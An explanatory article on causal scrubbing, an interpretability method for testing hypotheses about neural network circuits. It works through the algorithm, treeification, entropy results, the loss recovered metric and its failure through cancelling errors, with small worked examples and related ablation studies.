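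Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, examined how much of the damage from ablating a block depends only on the size of the change to its output. They took the change that mean ablation makes, shuffled its components and added the result instead. The shuffled change has the same size and enters at the same place, but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. On 50,000 images, removing one block from the smallest version of MambaVision, an image classifier, lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled changes lowered it by almost the same amount. In DeiT-Small, a more conventional vision transformer, some real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled ones, which shows that the control can detect a loss of content.

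Kousar and Zia also tried resampling on the small MambaVision model. The blocks ranked in almost the same order as under mean ablation, with a correlation of 0.96, but resampling did significantly more damage in seven of the 12 blocks and significantly less in none. They attribute this to resampling changing the activations more. In causal scrubbing, too, a drop in performance after resampling does not by itself prove that the network needed the information in the original activation.

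Another of their results supports causal scrubbing's practice of replacing all the unimportant parts together. Removing all six attention blocks in the last two stages of the small MambaVision model reduced accuracy about seven times as much as the six separate removals combined. When the blocks' changes were shuffled instead, and kept aligned across blocks, the ratio was only 2.5. Testing one block at a time missed most of what the blocks contributed jointly.

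Huang's *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested zero ablation in GPT-2 small with a different control. Huang used half of a set of word-copying examples to pick the five heads that did the most damage when zeroed. On the other half, zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. It was less clear that the heads were specific to copying. Zeroing them hurt copying more than arithmetic, but the gap was at least as large for about 8% of random sets of five heads, and for 27% in a larger rerun.

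Huang also found an error in existing code that was meant to zero one head but acted after the layer had mixed the heads' outputs. The faulty code's results were almost uncorrelated with the corrected code's, and the two shared none of their top five heads. Huang notes that zero ablation takes the model outside its normal range, but did not repeat the experiment with means or resampling. The controls therefore show that the chosen heads have unusually large effects under zero ablation, but not how much of each effect comes from using zero.

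*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) combines two checks. It measures how the effect of a fixed set of heads depends on what replaces their activations, instead of assuming one circuit is correct for every ablation. Its control repeats the whole procedure for selecting heads, because heads picked for their large effects can look important by chance.

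## The scrubbing algorithm step by step

The algorithm takes a hypothesis (G, I, c) and a dataset and estimates the scrubbed loss. It works through the model graph from the output to the input. Whenever it needs an activation, it picks a random input from those interchangeable at that node under the hypothesis, and does the same for the activations that feed into the node. Redwood Research describes a hypothesis as a blacklist of interventions, because the algorithm may make any replacement that the hypothesis does not rule out. It makes as many of these replacements as it can in every run.

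### The recursion

The parents of a node are the nodes that feed directly into it. A parent is important if the corresponding edge also exists in I. A single run goes as follows:

1. Draw a reference input x at random from the dataset and start at the output node.
2. For each important parent of the current node, draw a new input x′ that gives the matching node of I the same value as x does. Go to that parent and repeat this step and the next with x′ as the reference.
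3. For all the unimportant parents of the current node, draw one random input r and use their ordinary activations on r.
4. Once every parent has a value, compute the current node from those values.

The recursion stops at the input node, which returns its current reference. The value at the output node is then the loss for this run, and the average over many runs estimates the scrubbed loss. In pseudocode:

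```
scrubbed_loss(G, I, c, dataset):
    repeat many times:
        x = random input from dataset
        record scrub(output node of I, x)
    return average of the recorded values

scrub(n, x):                       # n is a node of I
    m = c(n)                       # the matching node of G
    if m is the input node: return x
    r = random input from dataset
    for each parent p of m:
        if p = c(q) for some parent q of n:        # important
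            x' = random input with q(x') = q(x)
            value[p] = scrub(q, x')
        else:                                      # unimportant
            value[p] = p(r)
    return m computed from value
```

We can follow one run on the earlier example, in which A tests whether z1 is greater than 3, B tests whether z2 is greater than 3, and D is true if either test succeeds. Suppose the reference is (5, 6, 7), where D′ is true. The draws might be:

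| Node | Value the new input must match | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | D′ = true | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | A′ = true, as on (8, 0, 4) | (5, 6, 7) |
| B | B′ = false, as on (8, 0, 4) | (1, 2, 9) |
| C | none | (2, 7, 1) |

Only z1 matters at A, so A keeps the 5 and takes z2 and z3 from another random input. B keeps the 2 and takes z1 and z3 from another random input. B′ is true on the reference input, but B now has an activation from an input where B′ is false. The hypothesis allows this because D′ is true in both cases. The output node then compares D's value with the label of the original reference input.

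The new input x′ has to match the reference input at the parent, not at the node the parent feeds into. If the algorithm instead chose separate inputs for A and B and required only that D′ be true on each, it could take A from (2, 7, 1) and B from (8, 0, 4). A's test fails on the first input and B's fails on the second, so even a network that fits the hypothesis perfectly would give the wrong answer at D. The pseudocode in the draft by Chan and colleagues contains this mistake, but the draft's description in words and the published pseudocode are correct.

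If no other input in the dataset matches the reference, x′ is the reference itself and nothing changes. This can happen with very specific features as well as continuous ones. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with the same first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and the same surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. A collection of web text probably contains only one such sequence. Researchers could avoid this problem if they could generate matching inputs instead of searching for them.

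A member of the team later concluded that a simpler procedure would not have been enough. The aim was a single number for the whole explanation, and they saw no way to get one without making all the replacements at once.

### Two bits and an OR

For a very small network, we can list every possible draw. The input consists of two fair bits, a and b, so the four inputs are equally likely. The label is a OR b, which is 1 unless both bits are 0. A node M computes a OR b from the two bits, so the model is always right. The loss is 0 when M equals the label and 1 otherwise.

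The correct hypothesis has nodes a′ and b′ for the two bits and a node M′ that computes a′ OR b′. To replace M's activation, the algorithm draws an input x′ with the same value of M′ as the reference. If the reference has label 0, x′ can only be (0, 0). If the label is 1, x′ is equally likely to be any of the other three inputs. The algorithm then replaces each bit separately, with one from an input that has the same value of that bit as x′:

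| x′ | Inputs that can supply a | Inputs that can supply b | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 0), (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (0, 0), (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 1) | 1 |

M equals the label of the reference whichever inputs supply the bits, so the scrubbed loss is 0, the same as the original model's loss.

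Now suppose that a researcher believes that only a matters. In this interpretation graph, M′ is simply equal to a′, and b is an unimportant parent of M. M keeps the reference's value of a but takes b from a random input r. There are eight equally likely cases:

| Reference (a, b) | Label | b from r | M | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
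| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model is wrong in two of the eight cases, so the scrubbed loss is 0.25. When a is 1, M is 1 whatever b is. When a is 0, M depends only on b, and a random b gives the wrong answer half the time.

A hypothesis can also leave out M, in which case M takes its activation from an unrelated input. M and the label are then independent and each equal 1 with probability ¾, so they differ with probability 2 × ¾ × ¼ = 0.375. Shuffling the labels would give the same loss, which is the zero point on the loss recovered scale.

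With a real dataset, a researcher has to sample instead of listing every case. If the true scrubbed loss is 0.25 in this example, the average over 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 0.014.

A variant of the same network shows how causal scrubbing tests what a component represents, as well as whether it matters. Let node P pass on a, let node Q be 1 only when b is 1 and a is 0, and let M be 1 if either is 1. This model is also always right. Suppose a researcher thinks Q represents b. If x′ is (0, 1), the algorithm may take Q's activation from (1, 1), because b is 1 there too. But Q is 0 on (1, 1), so M gives 0 instead of 1. This error occurs when the label is 1 (probability ¾), x′ is then (0, 1) (⅓), and Q's activation comes from (1, 1) (½). The scrubbed loss is the product of these probabilities, 0.125. The circuit contains both P and Q, so a test that ablated only the nodes outside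 it would have missed the mistake.

### A separate input for every path

In an ordinary run, the network computes each activation once and passes the same value to every later node that uses it. In causal scrubbing, each of those nodes can receive a value computed from a different input. Redwood Research illustrates this by drawing the model graph in treeified form, with a separate copy of the input for every path to the output. Replacing an activation then means changing the copies of the input upstream of it. The algorithm follows the same paths one at a time, without building the treeified graph.

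Take a new graph in which A is the input and D is the output. A feeds into B and C, B feeds into C and D, and C feeds into D. There are three paths from A to D:

```
Ordinary graph         Treeified graph
A → B → D              A1 → B1 → D
A → B → C → D          A2 → B2 → C → D
A → C → D              A3 → C → D
```

Let b, c and d be the functions that the nodes compute. On a single input x0, the output is

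d(b(x0), c(x0, b(x0)))

Suppose a researcher replaces the activation of B with its value on x1. The output becomes d(b(x1), c(x0, b(x1))), which mixes two inputs. If they also replace the activation of C with its value on x2, the output becomes d(b(x1), c(x2, b(x2))). This is still a mixture of two inputs, because x0 no longer affects anything. No set of replacements in the ordinary graph can make D depend on three inputs. In the treeified graph, the researcher can set the three copies of A independently and get

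d(b(x1), c(x3, b(x2)))

Treeification is useful when two nodes use different information from the same node. Suppose that, under the hypothesis, B encodes both the language and the topic of a text, D uses only the language, and C uses only the topic. Treeification lets the test check the claims about D and C separately. The activation sent from B to D can come from any text in the same language, and the activation sent from B to C can come from any text on the same topic. In the ordinary graph, B has only one activation at a time, so a replacement has to match both the language and the topic.

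Some researchers think this makes causal scrubbing stricter, because it tests combinations of activations that replacements in the ordinary graph cannot produce. A researcher who had used the method preferred to call it more expressive, because it lets researchers hypothesize that a head in the first layer matters only to one particular head in the next layer. Both descriptions fit the example, since the hypothesis about B is more detailed and also has to hold under more replacements.

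Miller and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing resamples branches inside and outside the proposed circuit and can use any number of inputs. The 51 inputs for the parenthesis classifier are four for each of two attention heads, 42 for a third head (one for each position in the sequence), and one for everything else. The algorithm runs the whole computation upstream of an unimportant node on the single input r.

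### Drawing unimportant inputs together or separately

Suppose a hypothesis treats four nodes as unimportant: R and S, which feed into V, and X and Y, which feed into Z. The researcher could take all four activations from one random input, use one input for R and S and another for X and Y, or use a separate input for each node. Chan and colleagues consider all three experiments reasonable, but each tests a slightly different hypothesis.

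The difference can decide whether a hypothesis passes. Suppose R is 1 or −1 with equal probability and S is always −R. V adds both to a signal t, which is also 1 or −1. The correct answer is the sign of t. R and S cancel, so V equals t on every input. If scrubbing takes R and S from the same random input, they still cancel and the model is always right. If it takes them from different inputs, their sum is −2, 0 or 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. V has the wrong sign when t is 1 and the sum is −2, or when t is −1 and the sum is 2, so the model is wrong a quarter of the time.

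In this network, R and S together give V no information about the answer. But V relies on the relationship between them, which drawing them separately destroys. The researcher's informal claim that "R and S don't matter" could mean either joint or separate draws, and they have to choose one to write the hypothesis formally. Separate draws correspond to the more specific hypothesis, because they allow every replacement that joint draws allow and more.

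By default, R and S share one random input, and X and Y share another. The version that Geiger and colleagues describe draws a separate input for each unimportant parent.

Chan and colleagues give two reasons for not giving every node its own random input. First, the result would depend on how the researcher drew the graph. An attention layer would get one random input if drawn as a single node, but 12 if drawn as 12 heads. Second, they want to preserve some of the usual correlations, though they are not sure which ones matter. If every node got its own input by default, most researchers would have to add claims about which nodes belong together just to keep the loss from becoming very high.

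A researcher who wants a different grouping can merge unimportant nodes, together with everything upstream of them. They then match the merged node with a new node in I that has the same value on every input. Since that value never changes, the algorithm can draw any input for the merged node, and the recursion needs no special rule for unimportant nodes.

### What the replacements preserve

Chan and colleagues use this rewrite to prove two results about the algorithm. They give every node of G a counterpart in I, then treeify both graphs so that each has n copies of the input. The copies all hold the same input in an ordinary run, but they usually hold different inputs in a scrubbed run, where the algorithm determines their joint distribution.

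The values that a node of I receives from its parents have the same joint distribution in a scrubbed run as in an ordinary one (Lemma 1). For example, if two features feed into the same node of I and are true together on 10% of the dataset, they will also be true together in 10% of scrubbed runs.

The proof follows the reference input from one node to the next. At the output, the reference is a random draw from the dataset. When the algorithm moves to a parent, the inputs fall into groups that share the parent's value in I, and x′ is a random member of the group that contains the reference. The probability of drawing a particular x′ is therefore

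P(group of x′) × P(x′ given its group) = P(x′)

So the new reference also has the distribution of the dataset, and repeating the argument shows that the same is true of the reference at every node. Each important parent of a node gets an input that agrees with that node's reference, so the values that arrive at the node in I are the same ones its reference would produce.

In the two-bit example, x′ is (0, 0) whenever the reference is (0, 0), which happens with probability ¼. Each of the other three inputs has probability ¾ × ⅓, which is also ¼. The bits that arrive at M′ are therefore still fair and independent.

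The lemma covers values in the interpretation graph, not the network's activations. In the variant with P and Q, the two nodes are never both 1 in an ordinary run. They can both be 1 in a scrubbed run if x′ is (1, 1) and Q's activation comes from (0, 1). Scrubbing can therefore change the joint distribution of the activations said to represent the features a and b, even though it preserves the joint distribution of the features themselves.

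Many ways of choosing the n inputs would satisfy Lemma 1. Using the same input for every copy is one of them, and it would test nothing. Theorem 2 identifies the choice that causal scrubbing makes, which is the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a random quantity is:

H(x) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible values. A fair bit has an entropy of 1, and a constant has an entropy of 0. According to the theorem, causal scrubbing makes the n inputs as random as possible while keeping the distributions in Lemma 1 intact. Any correlation between the inputs that the hypothesis does not require disappears.

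The idea of the proof is to cut across the treeified interpretation graph, separating the inputs from the output, and to move the cut towards the inputs one node at a time. The first cut goes through the values that feed into the output node, whose distribution Lemma 1 already fixes. Suppose the cut then moves past a node with output v, so that it crosses the node's incoming values u instead. Let w stand for all the other values on the cut. Since v is a function of u,

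H(u, w) = H(v, w) + H(u) − H(v) − MI(u; w | v)

where MI is the mutual information between u and w once v is known, meaning how much either still reveals about the other. Lemma 1 fixes H(u) and H(v), and H(v, w) was already as large as possible before the cut moved. Mutual information cannot be negative, so H(u, w) is largest when it is zero. This is the case in causal scrubbing, because the algorithm chooses the new input using only the value v, without regard to the rest of the tree. By moving the cut all the way to the inputs, Chan and colleagues prove the theorem. They also show that only one distribution reaches the maximum, as long as the number of possible inputs is finite.

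The two-bit network has three copies of the input, one each for a, b and the label. In an ordinary run the copies are identical, so their total entropy is 2 bits. If all three were independent, the total would be 6 bits. It is 5.19 bits under the correct hypothesis and 5.69 bits under the false hypothesis that only a matters, which allows more randomness because it doesn't restrict b.

Because causal scrubbing chooses swaps with maximum entropy, it measures how well a hypothesis does under typical permitted replacements, not the worst ones. For the mistaken claim that Q represents b, less random swaps could also satisfy Lemma 1. If Q always took its activation from (1, 1) when x′ was (0, 1), and from (0, 1) when x′ was (1, 1), the loss would be 0.25. If Q always took its activation from x′ itself, the loss would be 0. Causal scrubbing gives 0.125 because it is equally likely to make either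 choice.

### The cost of following every path

Treeification can make causal scrubbing very slow. An ordinary run calculates each node once and reuses the result. The scrubbing algorithm recalculates an important node for every path from that node to the output, because each path has its own random draws.

The problem is easiest to see in a graph made of diamonds. In a diamond, one node feeds into two others, and both of those feed into a fourth. If we stack n diamonds so that the last node of each is the first node of the next, a path can go either way at every diamond. The number of paths doubles each time we add one:

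| Diamonds | Nodes (3n + 1) | Paths (2ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 31 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 61 | 1,048,576 |
| 30 | 91 | 1,073,741,824 |

If every node is important, a single scrubbed run on a chain of 30 diamonds reaches the input more than a billion times, while an ordinary run calculates only 91 nodes.

Transformers have a similar structure, because information in the residual stream can go through a layer or around it. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through any of the 12 heads in an attention layer or bypass the layer, and then go through the following MLP layer or bypass it. This gives 13 × 2 = 26 choices for each of the 12 pairs of layers, or 26¹² ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁶ paths, even if we ignore the different positions in the text.

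Few hypotheses require anything close to this, because the algorithm branches only at important nodes. A researcher who treats most of the network as unimportant, or merges large parts of it into single nodes, can test a hypothesis about a large model with fairly little compute. More detailed explanations take more compute. In the comments on Redwood Research's post, a reader asked whether the algorithm would be slow for a densely connected interpretation. The person who replied confirmed that the running time could grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation, and mentioned several attempts to fix this. One possible shortcut is to follow only a small random part of the tree, but it is unclear how strict the test would remain.

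For this reason, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls causal scrubbing impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses. It introduces a search method, ACDC, that tests only hypotheses about which paths matter. ACDC keeps the original activations on the paths that matter under the hypothesis and takes all the others from a single second input. Each test is quick because it needs only two inputs, however many paths there are, but it could not have caught the mistake about Q.

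## Loss recovered, and how errors cancel in it

A scrubbed loss means little on its own. A loss of 0.25 could be excellent for one network and no better than guessing for another. Chan and colleagues therefore place it on a scale with two fixed points. One is the loss of the original model. The other is the loss after the researcher shuffles the labels, so that each of the model's answers meets the label of some other input. The formula is

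loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − shuffled-label loss) / (model loss − shuffled-label loss)

A hypothesis scores 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss where it was, and 0% if scrubbing does as much damage as shuffling the labels. In the network that computes a OR b, the model's loss is 0 and the shuffled-label loss is 0.375. The hypotheses about it and its variant with nodes P and Q get these scores:

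| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| M computes a OR b from the two bits | 0 | 100% |
| Q represents b (in the variant) | 0.125 | 67% |
| Only a matters | 0.25 | 33% |
| M is unimportant | 0.375 | 0% |

### Why the scale starts at shuffled labels

Shuffled labels are a generous starting point, because someone who knows only how common each label is can usually get a lower loss. In the OR example, always answering 1 is wrong only on (0, 0), which gives a loss of 0.25. If the scale started at 0.25, the hypothesis that only a matters would recover 0% instead of 33%, and the hypothesis that M is unimportant would recover −50%.

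Chan and colleagues chose shuffled labels as the baseline because they want to explain why the model makes the guesses it makes. Under the hypothesis that the model's outputs have nothing to do with its inputs, scrubbing takes each output from a random input, which has the same effect on the average loss as shuffling the labels. So a hypothesis that explains nothing scores 0%. A well-calibrated guess does not correspond to any such hypothesis, because the scrubbed network still gives its usual answers with its usual confidence, but sometimes to the wrong inputs.

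Log loss heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. Suppose a classifier chooses between two equally common labels and always gives the right one a probability of 0.99. Its loss is 0.01. With shuffled labels, it is confidently wrong half the time and its loss is 2.31, while answering "50%" every time would give a loss of only 0.69. Now suppose that under some hypothesis the scrubbed network still answers with 99% confidence but is right on 85% of inputs. Its loss is 0.70, so the hypothesis recovers 70% of the loss, even though always answering "50%" would give a slightly lower loss. The scrubbed network's answers still contain a good deal of information, since giving the same answers with 85% confidence would reduce its loss to 0.42.

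Similarly, one hypothesis about the parenthesis classifier recovered 72% of the loss, although its scrubbed loss of 1.22 was more than twice the 0.57 that a constant guess would get.

### Scores below 0% and above 100%

Loss recovered can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Suppose a model should output y, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and actually outputs y + R + S. R and S cancel, as they did in the earlier example, so the model is perfect, but R is now 10 or −10. With squared error, the shuffled-label loss is 2. If a hypothesis treats R and S as unimportant, scrubbing draws them separately, and their sum is 0 half the time and otherwise 20 or −20. The scrubbed loss is then 200 and the hypothesis recovers −9,900%, which shows that breaking a relationship the model relies on can increase the loss far more than shuffling the labels does.

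Scores exceed 100% when scrubbing lowers the model's loss. Suppose the error R is 1 or −1 and the error S always equals R, so the model is always off by 2. Its loss is 4, and the shuffled-label loss is 6. If the hypothesis omits the link between the two errors, scrubbing draws R and S separately. They then cancel half the time, which lowers the loss to 2 and gives a score of 200%. This score is no better than 0%, because the scrubbed loss differs from the model's by 2 in both cases.

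Chan and colleagues say the percentage is mainly an aid for comparing losses and is not very meaningful as a fraction. For a given model and dataset, a score closer to 100%, whether above or below it, means the hypothesis predicts the model's average loss more accurately. Comparing scores between models is riskier because the same percentage can correspond to very different gaps in loss.

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders also report a "loss recovered", but they measure it differently. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a layer's activations down into features and then reconstructs the activations from them. To grade it, researchers run the model with the reconstructed activations in place of the real ones. Their 0% is usually the loss when zeros replace the layer's activations, whereas causal scrubbing uses the loss with shuffled labels. A model with one layer zeroed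 may still predict fairly well or may fail completely, so 90% on one scale is not comparable to 90% on the other. The reconstruction also comes from the same input as the rest of the run, so the autoencoder score can show how much information is lost but not whether two inputs are interchangeable.

### Tests on graphs with known answers

Nobody knows the true explanation of a trained network, so a researcher can't check whether a high-scoring hypothesis is correct. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 (a forum username) and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by building small graphs whose workings they had chosen themselves. They wrote down the correct hypothesis for each graph, made it worse, and checked whether the scrubbed loss rose.

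Their first graph adds up four digits between 0 and 9 in a fixed order:

((x0 + x1) + x2) + x3

There are 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the graph could add the digits. Two are correct, because swapping x0 and x1 in the first addition changes nothing. All 24 give the same total for every input, so they differ only in their intermediate sums.

For the input [4, 9, 6, 1], the first addition in the graph gives 4 + 9 = 13. According to the reversed hypothesis, ((x3 + x2) + x1) + x0, the same node holds 1 + 6 = 7. If [4, 9, 6, 1] is the current reference at that node, the algorithm may therefore take the node's activation from [0, 2, 3, 4], where x3 + x2 is also 7. But the activation there is 0 + 2 = 2, which is 11 too low.

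Scheurer and colleagues tested each hypothesis with 10,000 resampled inputs and measured the squared error. The correct hypothesis had a scrubbed loss of 0. Shuffling the labels gave a loss of 68.2, close to the theoretical value of 66, which is twice the variance of a sum of four random digits. Between these extremes, the loss rose with the number of additions that a hypothesis got wrong, and equivalent hypotheses had about the same loss.

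However, the graph in this experiment always gives the right answer. The method's failures appeared when Scheurer and colleagues tested graphs that make mistakes. A false hypothesis could then pass the test because scrubbing helped the model on some inputs and hurt it on others, and these effects cancelled out in the average loss.

### A model that returns the wrong bit

In the simplest example, the input is two bits, with all four combinations equally common. The label is their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one bit is 1, but the model returns the first bit. The hypothesis is that the model returns the second bit.

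Since only the second bit matters under the hypothesis, scrubbing keeps the second bit and takes the first from a random input. But the model's answer depends entirely on the first bit, so each answer is now a coin flip:

| Input | Label | Model's answer | Model's error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
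| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing raises the error by 0.5 on two inputs and lowers it by 0.5 on the other two, so the average stays at 0.5 even though the hypothesis is wrong about which bit the model reads.

Scheurer and colleagues describe this as 100% of the loss recovered, but the score is strictly undefined here. The first bit carries no information about the XOR, so shuffling the labels also gives a loss of 0.5, and the formula divides zero by zero. They measured losses of 0.50 for the model, 0.50 for shuffled labels and 0.51 for the false hypothesis, and they attribute the difference to sampling noise. Putting such numbers into the formula would give an arbitrary result. To a lesser degree, this is true of any model that barely beats shuffled labels, because a small error in either loss then changes the percentage a lot.

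The raw loss can still expose some false hypotheses here. Suppose another researcher claims that the model returns a AND b, which is 1 only on 11. Scrubbing can then swap 00, 01 and 10 freely but must keep 11 unchanged. The average errors on the four inputs, in the order of the table, become ⅓, ⅔, ⅔ and 1, and the scrubbed loss rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The test rejects this false hypothesis but not the one about the second bit. For a model at chance level, whether a false claim passes the test depends on how its mistakes happen to line up with the labels.

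### A sum that is always too high

Scheurer and colleagues built a second example, in which the model does much better than chance, to answer a possible objection that a model no better than chance has no performance to explain. The input is a list of three digits from 0 to 9 and a last number that is either 1 or −1. The label is the sum of all four. The model computes this sum correctly and then adds 2, so its absolute error is always 2. The hypothesis is that the model adds up only the three digits and ignores the last number.

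Scrubbing replaces the last number with one from another input:

| True last number | Replacement | Probability | Model's error | Error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ¼ | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | ¼ | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | ¼ | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | ¼ | 2 | 2 |

The average error after scrubbing is (2 + 0 + 4 + 2)/4 = 2, the same as before. The shuffled-label loss is 6.0, so this time the formula works and the false hypothesis recovers exactly 100%.

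The replacement changes the output by 2 on half the inputs, but loss recovered doesn't show this because the model's output was already 2 too high. Lowering the output by 2 reduces the absolute error from 2 to 0, and raising it by 2 increases the error from 2 to 4, so the two changes cancel in the average loss.

With squared error, the model's loss would be 4 and the scrubbed loss would be (4 + 0 + 16 + 4)/4 = 6, so a researcher who compared the two would notice the increase. But the shuffled-label loss would be 55.5, so the hypothesis would still recover 96%. Ignoring the last number adds little error because that number contributes very little to the variation in the sum, and a researcher who saw only the percentage could easily dismiss the mistake.

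### Why poor models leave more room

The models in both examples make mistakes, and Scheurer and colleagues found that cancellation occurred mainly in such cases. They explain that a high loss gives a false hypothesis "more wiggle room" to do better on some inputs and worse on others.

The model's average loss, L, limits how much error can cancel. Loss on a single input usually can't fall below zero, so the decreases caused by scrubbing, averaged over all inputs, can be at most L. If scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged, the increases equal the decreases, so they are also at most L on average. For a perfect model, L = 0 and scrubbing can't lower the loss on any input, so any increase raises the average.

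Squared error shows more precisely when changes cancel. Let e be the model's error on an input and d the change that scrubbing makes to its output. The loss then rises by

average of (e + d)² − average of e² = average of d² + 2 · average of e · d

The first term on the right is never negative. If the model is perfect, e is always zero, so the second term vanishes and every change to the output raises the loss. If the model makes errors, and scrubbing tends to push the output towards the right answer where the error is large, the second term is negative and can cancel the first.

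This happens in the one-neuron network, where scrubbing moves the interference from some inputs to others. The average of d² is 5.12 and the other term is −5.12, so the hypothesis passes, as Chan and colleagues think it should. In the sum with the offset, a false hypothesis passes because the errors balance in much the same way, so the average loss does not distinguish the two cases.

Scheurer and colleagues use artificial examples and make no claim about how often errors cancel in trained networks. But the condition for cancellation is common, because many next words are impossible to predict with certainty, so even a very good language model has an average loss well above zero. A false hypothesis recovers exactly 100% of the loss only if its errors balance closely, but a partial balance is enough to raise its score.

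### Comparing losses input by input

The obvious remedy is to stop averaging so early. In the comments on the post, a reader pointed out that causal scrubbing usually takes the difference between two averages,

|average loss − average scrubbed loss|

and asked whether the problem would go away if researchers instead took the average of the differences,

average of |loss − scrubbed loss|

With the second formula, an improvement on one input can't make up for damage on another. The XOR example would score 0.5 instead of 0, and the sum with the offset would score 1 instead of 0. The reader expected that opposing causes could still cancel within a single input, but thought this was less likely in practice. The reader also said that even the method's developers disagreed about the question.

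Scheurer and colleagues also recommend looking at individual inputs instead of relying on average loss recovered, and report that researchers at Redwood had begun to do so. They accept that averages are more convenient while a researcher is still trying out different hypotheses.

Another reader proposed a Bayesian version of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the difference on each input and measures whether the increases outweigh the decreases. This would not help in either example because the increases and decreases are equally large and equally common, so the test would show no overall shift.

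Comparing losses input by input can also miss a change in the model's answers. If the right answer is 10, a model that predicts 12 has the same loss as one that predicts 8. A researcher has to compare the outputs themselves to detect a change from 12 to 8.

### Comparing the outputs directly

A commenter on the original post, eca, whose side of the exchange survives in *All of eca's Comments + Replies*, imagined a large network that fits the curve y = sin(x) very well. A researcher tests it on an unusual subset of the data where every label is 0, and finds a hypothesis that leaves the average loss unchanged. But a plot of the scrubbed network's output shows cos(x) instead of sin(x). Over a full cycle, both curves have an average squared distance from zero of ½, so the loss is the same even though the scrubbed network computes a very different function.

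Chan answered that the researcher chooses what to measure. To find out why the network outputs sin(x), the researcher should measure distance from sin(x). A researcher who measures squared error against the labels is instead asking why the network performs as it does on those labels, and cos(x) performs equally badly on them.

As eca replied, a researcher studying an unfamiliar network does not know beforehand that it computes sin(x). They can still measure how far the scrubbed network's output is from the original's on the same input, and prefer hypotheses that keep both this distance and the loss small. The distance needs no labels, so it also works on unlabelled data. eca expected the two measures to agree on a perfect model.

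For a network that outputs probabilities, a common distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives outcome i the probability p(i) and the scrubbed model gives it q(i), then

KL = Σ p(i) · log(p(i) / q(i))

The KL divergence between two sets of probabilities is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. A reader of the later post suggested averaging the KL divergence over all inputs, or keeping the usual loss function but using the original model's outputs as the labels. A second reader warned that the calculation has to compare probabilities for each input separately. For a network that gives a single output per input, the divergence between the two overall distributions of outputs would typically be infinite. Li and Janson use a measure of this kind for optimal ablation, and mention using the correct labels as a common alternative.

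Scheurer and colleagues thought KL divergence was an improvement but suspected that cancellation could still occur, because they blamed the averaging more than the choice of measure. The reader who had suggested KL divergence disagreed, and was right, because KL divergence is never negative, so its average is zero only if the two models agree on every input. Disagreements can cancel when the researcher averages each model's distance from the labels and then compares the averages, but not when the researcher compares the two models' outputs on each input before averaging.

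Matching outputs still don't prove that a hypothesis covers every part of the mechanism. Chan gave the example of a network that computes

f(x) = sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x)

with three separate components. A researcher who finds only one of the components that compute sin(x) can reproduce the output perfectly. If scrubbing takes the other two components from the same random input, they cancel each other there too, and neither the loss nor the outputs change. Chan compared this to the heads that copy names in GPT-2 small and their backups. He conceded that comparing outputs would let fewer false hypotheses through, but argued that it also has a price.

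### Should a hypothesis have to explain noise?

Chan and colleagues prefer the average loss mainly because part of what a network does may be noise, and a measure that compares outputs requires a hypothesis to reproduce that noise. Their extreme case is an untrained network with random weights. Its average loss is easy to explain, since its outputs have nothing to do with the labels. But to explain each individual output, a researcher would have to account for all the random weights, even though the network is doing nothing interesting.

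KL divergence has the same difficulty. Suppose the label is a coin flip, and a model gives heads a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, depending on some irrelevant detail of the input. Its average loss is 1.20. Resampling the detail leaves the average loss at 1.20, but it switches the probability of heads from 0.9 to 0.1, or the reverse, on half the inputs, so the average KL divergence is 0.88. By that measure, the claim that the detail is irrelevant to the model's performance looks badly wrong.

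We can compare the objections on three earlier examples by measuring how much scrubbing changes the output. The last column divides this change by the change that would result from taking the whole output from an unrelated input:

| Example | Change in average loss | Average squared change in output | Share of the largest expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR: model reads the second bit | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |
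| Sum with offset: last number is ignored | 0 | 2 | 4% |
| One neuron: interference is noise | 0 | 5.12 | 20% |

Comparing outputs exposes both false hypotheses, since neither change is zero. But the hypothesis about the neuron, which Chan and colleagues consider correct, does five times as badly as the false one about the sum. Ranking hypotheses by how well they preserve the outputs would therefore put these two in the wrong order. The measure shows that something is missing from a hypothesis, but not whether the missing part is useful information or noise.

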